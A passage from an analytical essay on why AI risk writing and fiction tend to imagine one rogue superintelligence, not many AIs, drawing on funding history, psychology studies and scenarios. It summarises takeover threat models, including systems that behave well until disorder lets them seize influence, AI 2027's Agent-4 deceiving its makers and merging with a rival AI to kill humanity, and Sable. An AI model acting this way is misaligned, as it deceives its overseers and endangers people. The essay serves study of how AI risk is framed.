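Arthur's model implies that a small subsidy can't revive an option once its rival has locked in. Suppose that in the earlier example the single-agent topic leads by 30 people. Those who naturally prefer the multi-agent topic now value it 26 points below its rival, so a grant worth 20 would change nobody's choice, while one worth 27 would win them all back. The small share of multi-agent work in safety papers might mean that $15 million was below the threshold. But by late 2025, many of the experts whom Saeri,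 Graham and colleagues consulted claimed knowledge of multi-agent risks. Strict lock-in would have prevented this clear growth in interest. The process was probably closer to the urn, in which the minority never disappears and every addition to it has some effect.

### Did the money follow the argument?

Perhaps the influence ran the other way, and donors and institutions backed work on a single superintelligence because they had heard the case for it and thought it was right.

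The order of events supports this. People at Oxford say that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner and left him "blown away", though Ough warns that the details are second-hand and Bostrom says there was no single turning point. Musk praised *Superintelligence* before he gave his $10 million. Karnofsky's case is stronger evidence than either, because he began as a critic, published his reasons and reversed his view of the subject's importance over several years. He is unlikely to have wanted only to fit in with a group whose donors he had first told to give elsewhere.

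Karnofsky came to believe that AI is dangerous, but nothing in the size or pattern of Open Philanthropy's early grants shows that he also came to believe one AI would take over. The reservations about Yudkowsky's institute suggest that he still doubted some of its views.

The founders were also unlikely to be a fair sample of futurists, because someone who expects a single program to decide humanity's fate, perhaps suddenly and with no second chance, has a strong motive to start an organisation at once. Moravec accepted that machines would replace people, Hanson thought it too early for much work on AI risk, and Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines. None of them had much reason to found an institute for preventing an AI catastrophe.

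Even if every futurist had been equally persuasive and equally well funded, those who believed in a sudden takeover by one machine would still have been the most likely to organise against it. This weakens the claim that the single-agent picture became standard by accident. The argument that the first superintelligence would outpace all others also had an influence beyond the people it convinced, because those people built the organisations that others joined when they later came to AI safety for other reasons.

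Outsiders tend to simplify the founding story. *Transformer* traces modern alignment to Yudkowsky. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, credits Bostrom with first describing alignment as a preventive project separate from making AI more capable. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of the community and now one of its fiercest critics, went further in the conversation with Hendrix, saying that without transhumanism and related ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about general AI. That seems too strong. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning in 1960 of "the dominance of the machine", and Good published his argument five years later. Worry about powerful machines predates Yudkowsky and Bostrom, although both men did much to shape it.

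### A field with other founders

One way to judge how much the founders of AI safety mattered is to compare the field with AI ethics, which studies the same technology but had different founders. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and notes the strong influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Its network analysis of more than 6,000 papers shows that safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own field, with few links between the two groups.

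Researchers in AI ethics usually write about harm from many ordinary programs used by employers and governments, and rarely about one machine with goals of its own. Wang's examples are typical: hiring algorithms that discriminate against women and racial minorities, and automated welfare systems that the political scientist Virginia Eubanks compared to a "digital poorhouse". This field had different founders and arrived at a plural picture of AI, but it was also answering a different question. Anyone who studies the harm done by existing software will find many programs, because many exist, regardless of who founded the field.

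The Center on Long-Term Risk is a closer comparison. Its founders belonged to the effective altruism movement, read the same forums as others in AI safety and took superintelligence just as seriously. But they worried most about suffering on an enormous scale, and thought that threats and wars between powerful AIs might cause much of it. In 2020 the centre published a research agenda on cooperation and conflict among AI systems. The founders' different main concern was enough to turn the whole organisation towards problems with several agents, even though they were considering the same technology in the same period.

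That is only one small organisation, but its example suggests that the whole field could have developed differently if a few more of its founders had started from conflict between AIs, or from Hanson's labour market. The example has less bearing on the public, since people who have never heard of these institutes also tend to imagine a single rogue computer.

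## Why a single antagonist is easier to picture and to tell

Film audiences watched a lone computer turn on its crew in 1968, decades before anyone founded an institute for AI safety, so the single-agent picture may owe its success to psychology. People may naturally imagine any intelligence as a mind with its own wishes and plans. A story about one such mind may also be easier to remember and repeat than a story about thousands. Either claim could be true without the other. For instance, Hanson's billions of uploads are all minds, but they don't form a single character.

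### Intelligence as a mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler wrote that people tend to imagine advanced AI as another mind because the only high-level intelligence they know belongs to human minds. He said this picture "has powerful intuitive appeal", and thought it survived even in technical work that avoids human psychology. A theorist who models an AI as a rational agent leaves out human values and mental limits but keeps a decision-maker at the centre, in what Drexler called a "mind-shaped slot". Bostrom had warned readers against thinking of a superintelligence as humanlike, and asked them to consider how many kinds of mind are possible. Drexler thought that minds of every kind were only a small part of the range of possible intelligent systems.

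He also listed assumptions that people carry over from animals. An animal is a separate individual that learns from its own experience, exists continuously and has to look after itself. None of this has to be true of software. A fleet of self-driving cars can pool its recordings, so one car's skid on ice improves the steering of all of them. Picturing the cars as either a thousand drivers or a single one would be misleading. A company can also start a program when a customer needs it and shut it down a minute later.

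Drexler returned to the subject in 2023, when large language models had become common. He found them very unlike living things, since they can play almost any human character without having goals of their own. But he conceded that a single model could do a much wider range of work than he had expected.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found a similar habit among academics. In *AI going rogue?*, they reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and concluded that humanlike pictures of AI prevailed. Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, and a considerable share link the loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or moral feeling. One predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues openly criticize this literature, and they based their conclusion on interpreting the papers rather than counting how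 many made each assumption.

They also quote the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which describes many AIs, since a single superintelligence can't outnumber people. Picturing AI as a mind can explain why writers give an AI its own goals, but not why they would imagine only one AI.

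Ordinary people don't seem to see much of a mind in today's AI. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and Anthis, 2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities, including AIs, animals and objects. They placed the AIs' ability to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and that of ants, and rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. They were more willing to hold AIs responsible, and considered a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

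People may still judge an AI's abilities by their own. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the summary of experiments in which participants assumed that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. They concluded too quickly that an AI was bad at everything else when it failed at something people find easy, and they expected too much of it when it succeeded at something people find hard.

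*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) suggests another reason people might think of many AIs as one. It reports two studies in which participants read about an assistant that had behaved immorally, then said what they thought of it and of other assistants like it. In the first study, with 720 people, one assistant's bad behaviour made participants think worse of the whole group, whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name. The damage no longer spread from one human to others, but it still spread from one AI to other AIs. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans. Someone who sees AIs this way has little reason to ask whether a story is about one AI or a thousand, because they would expect the thousand to behave the same way. But people can blame a group for one member's behaviour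 without believing that the group is a single agent.

### One face or a crowd

The claim that a single antagonist is easier to tell stories about often rests on a famous idea from research on charity, for which the evidence has turned out to be poor. The idea is that one person in need moves people more than a crowd does. If that were true of victims, it might also be true of villains.

In 2005 the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked 120 people how much they would give towards an expensive drug, either for one sick child or for a group of eight. Some participants saw names, ages and a picture, and others did not. These details increased the amount people offered for the single child but not for the group. A later replication used the same scenario with 1,835 Americans, who each imagined having just earned $5 and chose how much of it to give. Neither the number of children nor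 the identifying details made a detectable difference.

Other tests also found little or no effect. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which would account for 0.25% of the variation in people's responses. FORRT's replication database entry *Sympathy and callousness* records a failed attempt to repeat another well-known study, from 2007. The estimated effect was zero, and the upper end of the uncertainty range was only 0.3% of the variation.

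*The Devil You Know*, a 2005 paper by Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, reports that people punished an identified wrongdoer more severely than an equivalent unidentified one, even when the identification revealed nothing meaningful about the person. Small and Loewenstein thought that people have stronger feelings of every kind towards someone specific. Later experiments have given mixed results, and identification sometimes helped the offender. All of these studies involved human wrongdoers.

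Researchers have also run experiments on why people might want a powerful enemy. Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild argue in *An Existential Function of Enemyship* that people exaggerate their enemies' influence when they feel they have little control over their lives. In one of their four studies, people who generally felt they had little control attributed more influence to a personal enemy after reading about dangers they could not prevent. Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* explains that an enemy is attractive because people can define it, analyse it and perhaps even defeat it, whereas chaos gives them nothing to fight. This would fit AI risk rather well, because someone could in principle switch off a rogue machine but could not stop a bad equilibrium among forty companies that way. However, the studies didn't involve machines, and an enemy in them could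 be a political party.

A humanlike AI may also take attention away from the people who built it. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants in experiments by the researcher Joo blamed an AI more, and the humans involved less, when they saw the AI as having a mind. But when participants rated the AI and the company separately instead of dividing the blame between them, they did not blame the company any less. So the shift may depend partly on how an experimenter or storyteller asks the question.

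Only one of these experiments compared one machine with several. In *Rabble of Robots Effects* (2015), Fraune, Sherrin and colleagues showed people videos of either a single robot or a group. The robots resembled humans, animals or plain machines. Groups made people feel more positive about some types of robot and more negative about others, so the result does not suggest that a lone machine is always more frightening.

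### A paperclip maximiser and a fish farmer

The best-known thought experiment in AI risk can be told in one sentence. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose main goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into facilities for making them. He wanted to show that great intelligence can serve a worthless goal. He could have made the same point with two machines that had different goals, but then he would have had to explain how they share materials, whether they fight over them, and why neither asks humanity for help against the other. A good storyteller leaves out the second machine because these details are irrelevant to the point.

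Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a similar choice in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Much of the book argues that developers can't control what a trained AI will want, which would be just as worrying with ten such AIs. To show how humanity might die out, though, they tell a story about one AI, Sable, built by the fictional company Galvanic. Many copies of Sable work at the same time, but they share a purpose and a name, so readers can follow them as one character.

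Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019) opens by describing the stereotypical plot of this kind, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. Christiano then says that failure will probably look different.

In the first part of the essay, the trouble comes from goals that are easy to measure. A police force can reduce reported crime instead of preventing crime, and an investment can raise someone's wealth on paper without giving them more real control over anything. Machine learning is very good at pursuing measurable targets. As companies and governments hand it more decisions, the measured numbers improve while the things people cared about get worse. Eventually people can no longer understand the system well enough to correct it, an outcome Christiano called "going out with a whimper."

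The second part ends in sudden catastrophe. Developers train many systems and keep those that perform well. Some of these may perform well because they seek influence, and good behaviour is the best way to get it. They continue to behave until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes disorder. Some systems then stop cooperating, with no single system leading them, and their failures set off others. People find that they can't regain control of the machines or run the world without them.

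The essay did well among specialists in the 2020 survey, but it was hard to retell. That year Clarke, one of the three people who ran the survey, published a post to clarify the essay's first part, because readers had understood it in different ways. *Vox* headlined its article about the essay with the claim that an AI disaster wouldn't look like the Terminator, so even this story was presented to the public by contrast with a more familiar one.

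Later writers have developed similar ideas. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a new group of scenarios in which people lose power gradually, one of which involves a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy. It also argues that these accounts don't explain enough about the social processes they introduce. This also makes the scenarios harder to tell as stories, because a convincing account of gradual decline has to explain what happens to courts, elections, banks and newspapers, while a story about Sable only has to explain how it escapes.

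Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) is perhaps the most widely read essay in these circles about many agents harming one another. One of its examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so the pollution wipes out all their profit. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700. If one farmer then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. Each farmer gains $299 by switching off his filter, whatever the others do, but if they all do it, they earn nothing.

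The lake example has no villain, since Steve is only the first to give in, but Alexander named the process after one. He took Moloch, a god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice children, from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and readers now use the name as shorthand for any destructive competition. Alexander had been reading Bostrom, and he hopes a singleton will defeat Moloch. This would be a superintelligence that shares human values and tends the whole universe like a gardener. His popular essay is about the dangers of many competing powers, but it presents the threat as one demon and the solution as one machine.

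### Rivals who become one

Alexander also helped write *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It begins with several powers. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a Chinese rival, DeepCent, by a few months, and each country's government fears that the other will win. OpenBrain's researchers then discover that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. The story splits here into two endings.

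In one ending, the Americans decide they can't risk stopping. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and officials who want to stay ahead of China give that successor more and more authority. China's AI has also escaped its makers' control. The two AIs negotiate what looks to humans like a peace treaty and design a new AI, Consensus-1, to replace them. It kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the other ending, the Americans slow down and build an AI that obeys a small committee of officials and executives. China's AI is still misaligned but weaker, and it accepts a share of distant space in return for its cooperation.

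In *AI 2027*, people lose control in a multipolar world, where competition with China gives the Americans much of their reason to keep Agent-4 running. By the time humanity dies, the American and Chinese AIs have merged and the story has become unipolar. Even before the merger, the scenario treats hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 as a single character with one plan. The project's own short summary leaves out the merger, so anyone who reads only the summary sees a single AI, called "the AI", release the weapon.

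The same plot appeared almost sixty years earlier in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970. An American computer in charge of nuclear weapons discovers that the Soviet Union has built one too. The machines demand a connection, work out a common language and take over the world together. A merger is convenient for a writer, who has to follow only one machine afterwards. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom had also seriously discussed how rival AIs might come to act together, and *AI 2027* may include a merger because of such arguments.

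### Robots, computers and their audiences

Fiction had depicted both a single dangerous machine and many of them long before AI safety existed. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a factory produces millions of artificial workers, who rise up and kill every human but one. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL, the computer that controls a spaceship, murders most of the crew. In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet is a defence network that starts a nuclear war and builds an army of machines to hunt the survivors.

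However, an identical computer on Earth checks HAL's work, and the astronauts learn that something is wrong when it reports that HAL has made a mistake. The second computer plays no further part, and few viewers remember it.

| Work | Machines at the start | Who or what does the damage | Who holds power at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Millions | The robots together | The robots |
| *Colossus* | Two | Both, after joining | One merged machine |
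| Paperclip maximiser | One | The machine | The machine |
| "Meditations on Moloch" | Many competitors of every kind | Competition | One friendly machine, if things go well |
| "What failure looks like" | Many | Bad targets, or a chain of failures | Many machines |
| *AI 2027*, worse ending | Two main rivals | Their joint successor | One merged machine |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | One, in many copies | Sable | Sable |

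*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) names four screen stories that have given the public a way to imagine losing control of AI: *The Matrix*, *Terminator*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina*. *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* centre on a single machine. *The Matrix* has a whole machine civilisation and *Westworld* a park full of androids, yet both were very popular, and both give the audience individuals to follow, such as Agent Smith and Dolores. A popular story seems to need a small cast, which a writer can pick from a large population of machines. Christiano's essay has no cast, which may have limited its audience more than the number of AIs did.

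People can remember a story without believing it. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films make an AI takeover look like something for superheroes to deal with. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents repeatedly saw sets of four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. Because the test measured willingness to act, a story could do badly on it and still be widely retold.

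Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about an AI catastrophe made participants more afraid of one, but they remained much more worried about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll by AI Impacts, is the closest thing to a test of different AI risk scenarios. In its main round, 500 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people misusing their new power or events moving too fast to control.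 Arguments about dangerous new agents came next. The "multi-agent dynamics" argument, that AI will intensify harmful competition, was among the least effective.

This looks like modest support for the idea that agents are more persuasive than competition, but the poll is too limited to rely on heavily. Each argument had only about 45 readers, so on average nine moved up and seven moved down. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music, and readers rated it the third most compelling. The wording also didn't separate one AI from many. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents the argument about "competent non-aligned agents" in the plural, as a claim about "AI systems" that together come to control the future. The text on competition is more abstract and discusses selection pressure and nuclear standoffs. A reader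 might have preferred the argument about agents because it was more concrete, because it involved agents, or for some other reason.

There seems to be no published experiment in which one group reads about a catastrophe involving a single AI and another group reads about the same catastrophe involving a thousand. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run, since about 400 readers per version would usually be enough to detect a small difference. The experimenters could also ask readers to retell the story a week later, to see whether those who read about a thousand AIs remembered only one.

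### Readers who were not looking for a story

Even a clear result would mostly apply to the general public, who were not the first to adopt the idea of a lone superintelligence. Its first followers read *Creating Friendly AI*, weeks of blog posts about growth rates, and eventually Bostrom's demanding book. Yudkowsky also warned them against reasoning from films, complaining in a 2007 essay that people discussing AI kept bringing up *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as though these were evidence about what real machines would do.

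Stories can influence people even after they have been warned about it, and Yudkowsky's story about proteins ordered by mail is memorable. But Moravec, Kurzweil, Drexler and Hanson grew up with the same fiction and described worlds full of machines. If a lone villain were so much easier to imagine, they should have found it easier too.

Much specialist writing about a single AI isn't vivid. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sorts AI dangers by their features and classes a sudden loss of control as "single-agent". It notes that people who discuss this danger tend to focus more on preventing or aligning superintelligence than on concrete scenarios. Its own model of the danger has three steps: a superintelligent AI exists, it makes bioweapons and drones, and humanity dies out. The model is dry, but it is easy to remember and short enough for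 a journalist to use unchanged in a brief article.
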